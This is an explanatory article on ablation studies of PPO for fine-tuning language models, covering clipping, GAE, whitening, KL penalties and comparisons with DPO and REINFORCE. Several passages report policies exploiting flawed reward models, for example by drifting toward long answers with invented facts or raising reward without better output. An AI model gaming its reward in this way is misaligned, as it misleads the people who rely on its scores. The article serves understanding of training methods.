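# Ablation Studies of PPO in Language Model Fine-Tuning

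## The parts of PPO and what each is for

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the standard method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences.

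PPO has many parts, including a rule that limits each update, a second network that predicts rewards, several rescaling steps, and a few penalties and bonuses. Most of them date from work on small networks that learned from scratch. A language model can already write when reinforcement learning starts, and running PPO on it takes a lot of compute. Since 2023, researchers have therefore run ablations of PPO, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method and keep the rest fixed.

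A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it in stages. In the basic recipe from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), they first train it on example answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Next they collect human comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives a finished response one score. Then they improve the SFT model by reinforcement learning, with that score as the reward. A newer kind of training replaces the reward model with a verifiable reward, which comes from a program that checks whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests.

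### Text generation as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to text. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus the response so far. The action is the next token, $y_t$. The policy, $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, is the language model itself, which has weights $\theta$ and assigns a probability to each possible next token.

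Fine-tuning a language model differs from robot control in two ways. First, when the model picks a token, the new state is the old text with that token added, so nothing outside the model adds chance to the transition. A robot's next state also depends on the physics of its surroundings. Second, a response is scored only once it is complete, whereas a walking robot can earn reward at every step. Because every response ends, Shen and colleagues don't discount later rewards, which means setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 instead of a value below 1.

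PPO in this form needs four models. The policy and the critic are trained during the run, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. The critic predicts the final reward from a partial response. It is typically about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles memory and computation, according to Shen and colleagues. The reference model is usually a copy of the SFT model, and PPO penalizes the policy for drifting from it.

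### Sampling and scoring

At the start of each iteration, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The training program stores the probability the policy assigned to each token. These probabilities belong to the "old" policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and stay fixed while the policy changes later in the iteration.

The reward model then scores each finished response, and the program subtracts a KL penalty from every token's reward. The name comes from Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $R(x,y)$ for the score and $T$ for the last token, the reward for token $t$ is

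$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad r_T = R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_T \mid s_T)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_T \mid s_T)}.$$

With a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts about 0.035 from the reward for a token that has probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference model. It slightly increases the reward for a token that has become less likely than under the reference model, but averaged over the policy's own samples, it never raises the reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty encourages exploration by keeping the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer, and also keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A high score on very different text may not indicate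 a good response.

### The critic and the advantage

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, raises the log-probability of every token in a response in proportion to the response's reward, usually after subtracting an expected reward, called a baseline, to reduce noise. Because all the tokens share one reward, it is hard to tell which ones deserve credit. If a good opening is followed by a careless ending, both get the same low reward, and it takes an average over many samples to show that the opening was good.

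The critic addresses this credit-assignment problem. It gives each state a value $V(s_t)$, its prediction of the reward still to come, and a rise in that prediction after a token suggests that the token helped. PPO turns these predictions into an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better the token did than expected. The usual formula is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots:

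$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $\delta_t$, the critic's prediction error at token $t$, is the reward received plus the change in the critic's prediction. The advantage is a weighted sum of these errors from token $t$ to the end, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink for later tokens. In practice, programs compute the advantage backwards from the last token, using $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$.

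In this example, a response has four tokens and a final reward of 1, with no discount and no KL penalty. The critic's predictions before the four tokens are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value before the token | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.3 |
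| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At λ = 0, the first token gets credit only for the rise in the critic's prediction from 0.2 to 0.4. At λ = 1, it gets the observed reward minus the critic's prediction before that token, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. At λ = 0.95, its credit is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.9025 × 0.2 + 0.857 × 0.3, or about 0.73.

The choice of λ matters when the critic is wrong. Suppose it had mistakenly valued the text after the first token at 0.1 instead of 0.4. At λ = 0, the first token's advantage would fall to −0.1, and PPO would make a useful token less likely. At λ = 0.95 the advantage would barely change, to 0.72, and at λ = 1 it would stay at 0.8. However, a higher λ makes the advantage more sensitive to luck in the rest of the response. If the same opening had led to a failed response with reward 0, its advantage at λ = 1 would drop from 0.8 to −0.2, although the token was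 the same; at λ = 0 it would remain 0.2. The first kind of error is called bias and the second variance. In their 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more dangerous, because more samples reduce variance, while a biased estimate can lead to a poor solution however many samples there are.

Some later methods don't use a critic. GRPO and RLOO, for example, compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses that the policy sampled for the same prompt.

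Before using the advantages, most implementations whiten them, that is, rescale them to unit variance. For a set of numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, each $x$ becomes

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 10^{-8}}}.$$

Whitening is meant to keep updates stable, so that their size does not depend on whether a reward model gives scores around 1 or around 100. It also changes the signs of some advantages. Applied to the four λ = 0.95 advantages alone, it would give 1.37, 0.26, −0.22 and −1.41, so the last two tokens of a fully successful response would become less likely. Real implementations whiten across all the tokens of many responses, so the sign depends on how the other responses did. Some also whiten the rewards beforehand but add the mean back, $\tilde{x} + \mu$. Otherwise, every token's reward would shift by the same amount, which would in effect reward or penalize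 the policy for each extra token.

### The gradient steps

Sampling text from a large model is slow, so PPO uses each batch several times. This is the feature that the 2017 paper set out to make safe. Schulman and colleagues observed that repeated steps on the same data with the plain policy gradient often changed the policy destructively. An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), prevented this by solving a constrained optimization problem at every update, which was complicated and costly. PPO replaces the constraint with ratio clipping. For each token it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one,

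$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

and then maximizes the average over tokens of

$$L_t^{\text{clip}} = \min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective for a token sampled at probability 0.10 stops improving once that probability rises above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if the advantage is negative. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided, so if other updates have lowered the probability of a token with positive advantage to 0.05, the gradient still raises it.

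At the start of each iteration, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio equals 1. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) notes that the first gradient step is therefore the same as it would be without clipping. Clipping can act only from the second step on, so a single large first step can carry the policy past the limit before clipping has any effect.

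The critic learns from the same batch. Its target for each state is $\hat{R}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, with the advantage taken before whitening, and its basic loss is the squared distance from that target. Many implementations add value clipping, a limit on how far a prediction may move in one round of updates:

$$L_t^{V} = \max\left[\left(V(s_t) - \hat{R}_t\right)^2,\; \left(\text{clip}\left(V(s_t),\, V_{\text{old}}(s_t) - \epsilon_v,\, V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \epsilon_v\right) - \hat{R}_t\right)^2\right].$$

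For the first token of the example, the old prediction is 0.2 and the target at λ = 0.95 is 0.93. With $\epsilon_v = 0.2$, the gradient vanishes once the new prediction passes 0.4, so the critic can't move further toward the target until the next batch. If the prediction moves away from the target or overshoots it, the unclipped term determines the loss and moves the prediction back. Value clipping is meant to keep one noisy batch from changing the critic's predictions sharply. Shen and colleagues classify it as a stabilizing detail that many implementations omit.

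The last standard part is the entropy bonus,

$$S_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is large when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. Its purpose is to keep the policy exploring. The full objective for one token is $L_t^{\text{clip}} - c_1 L_t^{V} + c_2 S_t$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed weights. Some language-model recipes add a further term, an ordinary language-modeling loss on pretraining text, to protect what the model already knew; this variant has the name PPO-ptx. After a few passes over the batch the program discards it, and the updated policy writes new responses.

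### A typical configuration

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced an early OpenAI project that trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. The reproduction trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The training settings reasonably represent ordinary practice in 2024.

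| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| λ in GAE | 0.95 |
| Discount factor γ | 1 |
| Ratio clipping range ε | 0.2 |
| Value clipping range | 0.2 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 |
| Weight of the critic's loss | 0.1 |
| Responses per batch | 512 |
| Responses in the whole run | 1,000,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 |

Each batch forms a single minibatch, so the policy takes four gradient steps per batch, and clipping cannot affect the first step. The list does not include an entropy bonus.

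Both clipping ranges are set to 0.2, but in different units. The ratio limit is a proportion, while the value limit is in units of reward, so its strictness depends on the reward model's scale. The scores of Huang and colleagues' reward models had standard deviations between about 1.4 and 1.9, so a value limit of 0.2 is narrow unless the program also whitens the rewards.

Several smaller choices support the main parts. Huang and colleagues start the critic from the reward model's weights so that its first predictions are sensible. They switch off dropout, which disables random units of a network during training, because it would make the probability ratios differ from 1 before any learning. They give a fixed score of −1 to any response without an end-of-text marker, since the reward model learned to score only complete responses.

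### What ablations found in robot control

The first PPO ablation appeared in the 2017 paper that introduced the method. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy earned 0 and the best result earned 1. PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, largely because the trained policy did far worse than the random one on one task. Replacing clipping with a penalty on KL divergence from the previous policy gave an average of 0.74 at best.

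Engstrom and colleagues reached a very different view of clipping. They compared the published algorithm with OpenAI's code and found nine additions that the paper barely described or left out, including value clipping, reward scaling, a special way of setting the initial weights, and a learning rate that falls during training. They then trained agents with and without these additions, using at least 80 agents for each average.

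| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without the additions | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions, no ratio clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO without the additions | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

The additions mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, and PPO with the additions but no clipping did better than PPO with clipping alone. PPO without clipping had scored −0.39 in the 2017 study, but that study left settings such as the learning rate unchanged when it removed clipping. Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings, and the learning rates that suited the unclipped policy were five to seven and a half times lower than those for standard PPO. The smaller steps probably replaced some of the effect of clipping. The search also covered the additions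 for the unclipped agents, while standard PPO kept the set in OpenAI's code, which gave the unclipped version some advantage.

The largest study of this kind is *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), for which Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five robot tasks and varied over 50 design choices. PPO's clipped objective beat the alternatives on four of the tasks and was among the best on the fifth. Making several passes over each batch was crucial, and λ = 0.9 worked well on all five. Value clipping hurt at every threshold they tried, and whitening the advantages made little difference. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties helped on only one task. They conjecture that this is because the clipped objective already restrained the policy and careful initialization already made it explore.

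Not all of this carries over to language models. The KL penalties in that study measured distance from the previous policy or from a standard normal distribution, whereas the penalty in language-model training is meant to keep the policy close to a capable pretrained model.

### Three ways to run an ablation

A common ablation design removes one part of the full recipe per run, which measures what that part contributes when all the others are present. Another starts from a plain version and adds parts in sequence, recording the gain at each step. A third tests every combination of parts.

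These designs can give different results for the same algorithm. If two parts each prevent the same kind of collapse, a model might score 40 with neither and 60 with either one or both. Removing either part from the full recipe leaves the score at 60, so both look useless, but when they are added in sequence, the 20-point gain is attributed to whichever came first. If two parts work only together, the model might score 60 with both and 40 otherwise. Removing either part then lowers the score by 20 points, so each looks worth 20, but when they are added in sequence, the whole gain is attributed to whichever came last. In both cases, testing every combination is the only way to see how the parts interact.

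With ten parts, removing them one at a time or adding them in sequence takes 11 configurations, while testing every combination takes 1,024. Engstrom and colleagues had enough compute to test every combination for only four of their nine additions, which meant 16 configurations, each with five random seeds and a range of learning rates. They found that reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate were all necessary for the highest rewards, but value clipping was not. To use less compute, Andrychowicz and colleagues grouped choices that they expected to interact, sampled random combinations within each group, and looked at which values appeared among the best agents. They warn that varying one choice while holding fixed the choices it interacts with can mislead.

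Language-model researchers have rarely had budgets that large. Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds. Zheng and colleagues ran most of their trials on a subset of their data and stopped each run once they had seen enough to compare methods. The team tested most tricks one at a time on plain PPO, combined the useful ones into a recipe called PPO-max, and then used that recipe to test changes to the starting weights. A trick that stabilized plain PPO may therefore contribute little within PPO-max, where other constraints already stabilize training.

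## Chat-model studies of 2023 and 2024 and their recipes

By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that reinforcement learning on human preferences could improve a large chat model. Other groups struggled to repeat this because PPO runs on language models often failed, and every failure was expensive. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance tested PPO's parts to find a version that would train reliably. Three more studies followed in 2024, one on summarization, one on dialogue and programming, and one on a broad set of chat skills.

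### A rising reward without better answers

Zheng and colleagues ran most of their tests on a Chinese chat model with 7 billion parameters. They started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA further pretrained on Chinese text, and fine-tuned it on a million example instructions and conversations. Professional annotators compared 39,000 pairs of responses for the reward model, about four fifths for helpfulness and the rest for harmlessness. PPO then ran on 28,000 prompts, with 128 responses per batch.

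Human readers and GPT-4 did not find the responses from plain PPO any better, even though the training losses settled and the reward kept rising. The policy had shifted toward a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Zheng and colleagues call this failure pattern collapse.

The reward model's mistakes suggest how this happens. In the Chinese test pairs where its scores differed most from the annotators' judgments, the responses it scored higher were noticeably longer and tended to contain invented facts. For a question about the gymnast Zou Kai, it scored a long biography with the wrong birth date and birthplace well above a short, correct one. The English reward model gave lower scores to responses that admitted a lack of information. A policy trained on such scores gets more reward for long responses and invented facts. Accuracy on held-out pairs was also a poor guide to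 how well PPO would do. After 200 training steps, a reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass over the data, yet PPO did badly when it started from the 200-step version.

Because the team could not detect the collapse from the reward, it also tracked the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, the average length of responses, and perplexity, which is low when a model is confident about each next token. A collapsed policy wrote uniformly longer responses with low perplexity, and its KL divergence changed sharply during training.

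These curves became the main evidence for or against each part of PPO, mostly with a single training run per setting. They are useful for spotting a run that is going wrong but are much weaker evidence that a run is going well, since a policy that learned nothing would also show a steady length and a KL divergence near zero. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that they aimed for stability more than final performance, and that stability does not guarantee a better model.

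### The PPO-max recipe

From these tests the team assembled PPO-max, which has eight ingredients:

- whitening the rewards with a running mean and variance, then clipping them to a fixed range
- a KL penalty on every token
- a critic that starts from the reward model's weights
- a period in which only the critic trains, before the policy starts to change
- value clipping
- gradient clipping, which shrinks any update whose overall gradient exceeds a set size
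- a small buffer of stored responses, so that the policy learns from recent samples
- a language-modeling loss on pretraining text, as in PPO-ptx

Zheng and colleagues included gradient clipping even though runs with different clipping limits were hard to tell apart. They kept it because PPO implementations usually enable it by default. Their list of ingredients omits ratio clipping, PPO's best-known feature, which they discuss only in an appendix on minor tricks.

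PPO-max trained stably for 10,000 steps. Annotators then compared the resulting model's responses with the SFT model's on prompts that neither model had seen in training. On English harmlessness prompts, such as a request for a scam aimed at old people, they preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5% of the time; the rest were ties. On English helpfulness prompts the margin was much smaller, 44% to 30%. GPT-4's judgments were similar, but with more ties on the harmlessness prompts. When GPT-4 compared the English models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, the SFT model lost 45% of the time and the PPO-max model 24%. For the Chinese models, the figures were 37% and 29%.

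All of these comparisons tested PPO-max against the SFT model or ChatGPT, not plain PPO. The results are good evidence that the whole recipe improves on supervised fine-tuning, especially for refusing harmful requests, but they can't show which of its eight components contribute to the improvement.

### Reproducing OpenAI's summarizer

Huang and colleagues chose summarization for their reproduction because short summaries are quick to generate and easier to judge than general chat. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an openly released family of language models, on 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries of at most 53 tokens. To make the results easier to repeat, they used one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate rate for each. GPT-3.5 judged each model's summary against the human-written one, with the two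 presented in random order.

The reproduction depends on the rule that gives a score of −1 to any summary without an end-of-text marker. The policy always generates 53 tokens, and the program cuts the text at the first marker. The reward model's score is valid only at that marker, and its outputs at other tokens are almost always negative. For one summary, they began at −4.87, and the score at the marker was 0.65.

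The rule gives every summary a defined reward and is also meant to discourage rambling. It can discourage rambling only if finished summaries score above the −1 given to unfinished ones. In two examples from Huang and colleagues, the largest reward model scores the 1B SFT model's finished summaries at −3.4 and −4.0, so a policy at that level could raise its reward by not finishing. The model must first learn to stop during supervised fine-tuning. Many programs pad short training examples with the end-of-text token and ignore every copy of that token when computing the loss, so the model never learns to produce it. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate padding token.

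Two of the four 1B runs repeated the failure Zheng and colleagues saw. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85. With a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward, yet both runs still had a higher total reward. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the text ran whole sentences together without spaces.

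The reward model was probably at least part of the cause. The 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, worse than chance, while the 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. PPO had raised the reward as intended, but the reward was a poor predictor of the judge's preferences.

Length also complicates the results of the successful runs, because PPO models wrote longer summaries than SFT models and their win rate rose with length. Huang and colleagues therefore compared summaries of similar length, and PPO still beat SFT across the range of lengths. This is stronger evidence for PPO than a raw win rate, but it supports OpenAI's recipe as a whole, since reward whitening was the only part of PPO that the team ablated.

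### Adding parts in a fixed order

By early 2024, many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model, a critic or sampling during training. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, however, had used PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) investigated whether PPO's weak benchmark results came from poor settings.

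They ran their ablation on three datasets. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses, they used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For APPS and CodeContest, which consist of programming problems with tests, they used Code Llama with 34 billion parameters. On APPS, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The study therefore covers both main settings for PPO on language models, human preferences and verifiable rewards.

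The team measured outcomes on HH-RLHF by the average score from a reward model it had not used in training. For the programming problems, it used pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k generated programs solves.

The baseline PPO used a batch size of 64. The team then added advantage whitening, a larger batch, and a moving reference model in turn, keeping each change when adding the next. A moving reference model's weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, so the KL penalty does not tie the policy to its starting point for the whole run.

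| | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory, pass@5 | APPS interview, pass@5 | APPS competition, pass@5 | CodeContest, pass@10 | CodeContest, pass@100 | CodeContest, pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage whitening | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
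| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 13.7% | 21.4% |

On HH-RLHF, plain PPO raises the score by 0.174, and the three added parts together raise it by only another 0.012. The table gives one number per configuration and no repeated seeds, so differences that small could be noise.

The programming results are very different. On introductory APPS problems, plain PPO cuts the SFT model's pass rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Advantage whitening brings it back to 38.1%, and the other two parts raise it to 44.4%. On CodeContest, plain PPO solves more problems than the SFT model with 10 or 100 attempts but fewer with 1,000. PPO seems to have made the model more reliable on some problems while losing solutions that the SFT model found only occasionally.

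Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the greatest benefit. In their table, however, adding advantage whitening produces at least as large a gain in every column. Their claim makes more sense if gains are measured against the SFT model, because on introductory APPS problems whitening only recovers what PPO had lost relative to that model, and the larger batch produces the first real improvement over it.

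Both numbers may also depend on the order in which the changes were added. Whitening added 20 points at a batch size of 64. It might add far less at 512 if a larger batch makes training steadier by itself, but the team did not run a large batch without whitening.

CodeContest pass@10 falls from 6.8% to 5.1% with the larger batch and returns to 6.8% with the moving reference model. The percentages in the CodeContest columns match counts out of 117 problems, so the drop is probably from eight solved problems to six.

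A separate experiment gives better evidence on batch size. The team trained Code Llama 13B on APPS with batches of 64, 128, 256 and 512, and the pass rate rose with batch size at all three difficulty levels. With batches of 64, the trained model did worse than the SFT model. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues report a gain of about 10% from 64 to 512 and recommend batches of at least 512 responses.

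Rare rewards are a likely reason. If one program in a hundred passes its tests, a batch of 64 contains no working program for the policy to learn from 53% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a batch of 512. A reward model for chat gives every response a graded score, so even in a small batch the scores distinguish better responses from worse ones.

Model size may also contribute to the contrast between chat and programming, since the chat model in the ablation had 7 billion parameters and the programming model had 34 billion. Size clearly matters on APPS, where introductory pass rates with the improved recipe rose from 38.6% to 44.4% at 34B and from 33.7% to 36.4% at 13B, but fell from 30.0% to 29.4% at 7B.

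With these settings, PPO beat DPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses on 42 of 100 HH-RLHF prompts and DPO's on 30, and human judges favored PPO 45 to 29. On CodeContest's test set, where each system could generate 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten, PPO solved 22.4%, DPO solved none, and a version of DPO that repeatedly trained on fresh samples solved 3.2%.

### Algorithm, data and reward model

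PPO's advantage over DPO looks much smaller in a wider comparison. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned TÜLU 2 13B, an open chat model built on Llama 2, varying the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used during PPO. They evaluated the resulting models on 11 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

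To compare the algorithms, they trained the same starting model with PPO and with DPO on five datasets, giving both the same preference pairs.

| Preference data | Average with DPO | Average with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scores higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average and 1.2 at most. Its average score varies by 6.3 points depending on the dataset, from 55.9 to 62.2. UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, consists of model-written responses rated separately on qualities such as helpfulness. The team averaged these ratings into one score.

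PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average gain of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers often preferred toxic responses. Training on that dataset lowered the safety score from the SFT model's 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two algorithms' safety scores were within a point of each other.

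The two studies used different measures to compare PPO with DPO on HH-RLHF, and their results seem to disagree. Xu and colleagues found a clear lead for PPO, 0.718 to 0.611, using a reward model that predicts human preferences. PPO is designed to raise that kind of score. Ivison and colleagues found almost no lead on benchmarks, which mostly test skills that preference data may barely affect. Factual knowledge, for instance, stayed within about a point of the SFT model regardless of the data or algorithm.

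Better reward models also made little difference to the policy's average score. The team used four, which had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of datasets. The mixture raised the 13B model's score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy PPO trained with that model averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 from the weaker reward model. The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the average to 62.8, with the clearest gain in grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

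The team concludes that data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the choice of prompts. Lambert, a co-author, similarly wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that variants of an algorithm normally differ less than the popular datasets do. If replacing the entire algorithm shifts a broad average by less than a point, the effect of changing one part of PPO in a chat model may be too small to detect without many seeds. Lambert also reported that some prominent colleagues considered the open-source tools for large-scale training largely broken. If they were right, some published differences between PPO variants may reflect bugs in the code.

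### The recipes compared

The table below covers the three studies that describe their PPO settings part by part. Zheng et al. and Xu et al. both tested the KL penalty and kept it. They disagree about advantage whitening. It made the largest difference in the programming experiments, but Zheng et al. recommend constraining the rewards instead. A dash means a study's published settings do not mention the part.

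| Part | PPO-max | Huang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping | Tested, not a listed ingredient | Kept, untested | Kept, untested |
| λ in GAE | 0.9; also tried 0 and 1 | 0.95, untested | 1, untested |
| Value clipping | Kept, tested with other limits | Kept, untested | Kept, untested |
| Reward whitening or clipping | Both kept, tested | Whitening optional, tested | Clipping only, untested |
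| Advantage whitening | Tested, not a listed ingredient | Kept, untested | Kept, tested |
| KL penalty | Kept, tested | Kept, untested | Kept, tested |
| Reference model | Fixed | Fixed | Moving, tested |
| Entropy bonus | Dropped after tests | – | – |
| Language-modeling loss | Kept, tested | – | Dropped, untested |
| Critic's starting weights | Reward model, then separate training; tested | Reward model, untested | – |
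| Responses per batch | 128, untested | 512, untested | 512, tested from 64 up |

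## The argument that a pretrained policy does not need PPO's machinery

Most studies of PPO on chat models tried to improve it, but Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at Cohere (2024) question in *Back to Basics* whether it is needed at all. They argue that PPO guards against problems that seldom arise when training starts from a capable language model.

The argument has three premises. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so its gradients are steady enough without a critic. The policy changes slowly, so ratio clipping has little effect. Because the reward model scores only finished responses, a whole response can be treated as a single action. Removing the critic, clipping and per-token actions from PPO leaves REINFORCE, and sampling several responses per prompt turns REINFORCE into RLOO. Both beat PPO in the paper's experiments.

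Those experiments used OpenAI's TL;DR Reddit summarization dataset and Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH). The team trained Pythia 6.9B on both and Llama 7B on HH.

### Concentrated probabilities and noisy gradients

Several earlier studies had found REINFORCE too noisy for text, where each step has tens of thousands of possible actions. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that those studies started from random or weak models. To see how many tokens a good model is likely to choose from, they measured the token probabilities of their Llama SFT model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000. After the first token of a response, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 had more than 90%. They conclude that gradient noise is already low, so reducing it further with a critic isn't worth the bias the critic adds.

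They tested this by training Llama on HH with PPO at four values of λ. The reward during training was highest at λ = 1 and fell at each lower value (0.95, 0.5 and 0), as the advantage depended more on the critic. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot tasks, by contrast, λ = 0.9 had worked well.

The concentration of probability reduces noise less than the percentages suggest. If the top token has 60% of the probability on average, a sampled response of 60 tokens still contains about 24 that were not the model's first choice. The effect on the gradient is easy to bound. With respect to the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities $p_v$, the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability has an average squared length of

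$$1 - \sum_v p_v^2.$$

This noise term is almost exactly 1 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, and between 0.40 and 0.64 for a model whose top token averages 60%. Pretraining therefore cuts this source of noise by only about half. The batches of 512 to 2,048 prompts and the low learning rate probably account for much of the remaining reduction in noise.

A poor critic could also explain the results of the λ experiment. At λ = 0, the critic alone determines every advantage before the last token. Even at λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05, in the first token's advantage for a 60-token response, and the weight is smaller for longer responses. An inaccurate critic would thus produce the same ranking of λ values whether or not the gradients were noisy. The team did not report how accurate its critic was. The experiment is good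 evidence that, on one model and one dataset, this critic's errors did more harm than the noise it removed would have done, but a lower λ might work better with a more accurate critic.

### Small updates and rare clipping

Ratio clipping matters only if the policy moves far from the version that generated the responses. It seldom did in the Cohere experiments, where clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average for every combination of model and dataset.

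The team then trained Llama on HH at λ = 1 without ratio clipping or value clipping, and the reward did not suffer. Next it removed the probability ratio itself, again without harm, and if anything the simpler versions did slightly better. What remains is an algorithm that Ahmadian and colleagues call Vanilla Policy Gradient, or Vanilla PG, with the gradient

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i - b(s_t)\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

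The inner sum is the total reward from token $t$ onward. The baseline $b(s_t)$ is still a learned network that predicts this sum from the partial response, so Vanilla PG effectively has a critic. At lower λ, PPO uses its critic's predictions in place of some of the observed reward, while Vanilla PG only subtracts the baseline's prediction from that reward.

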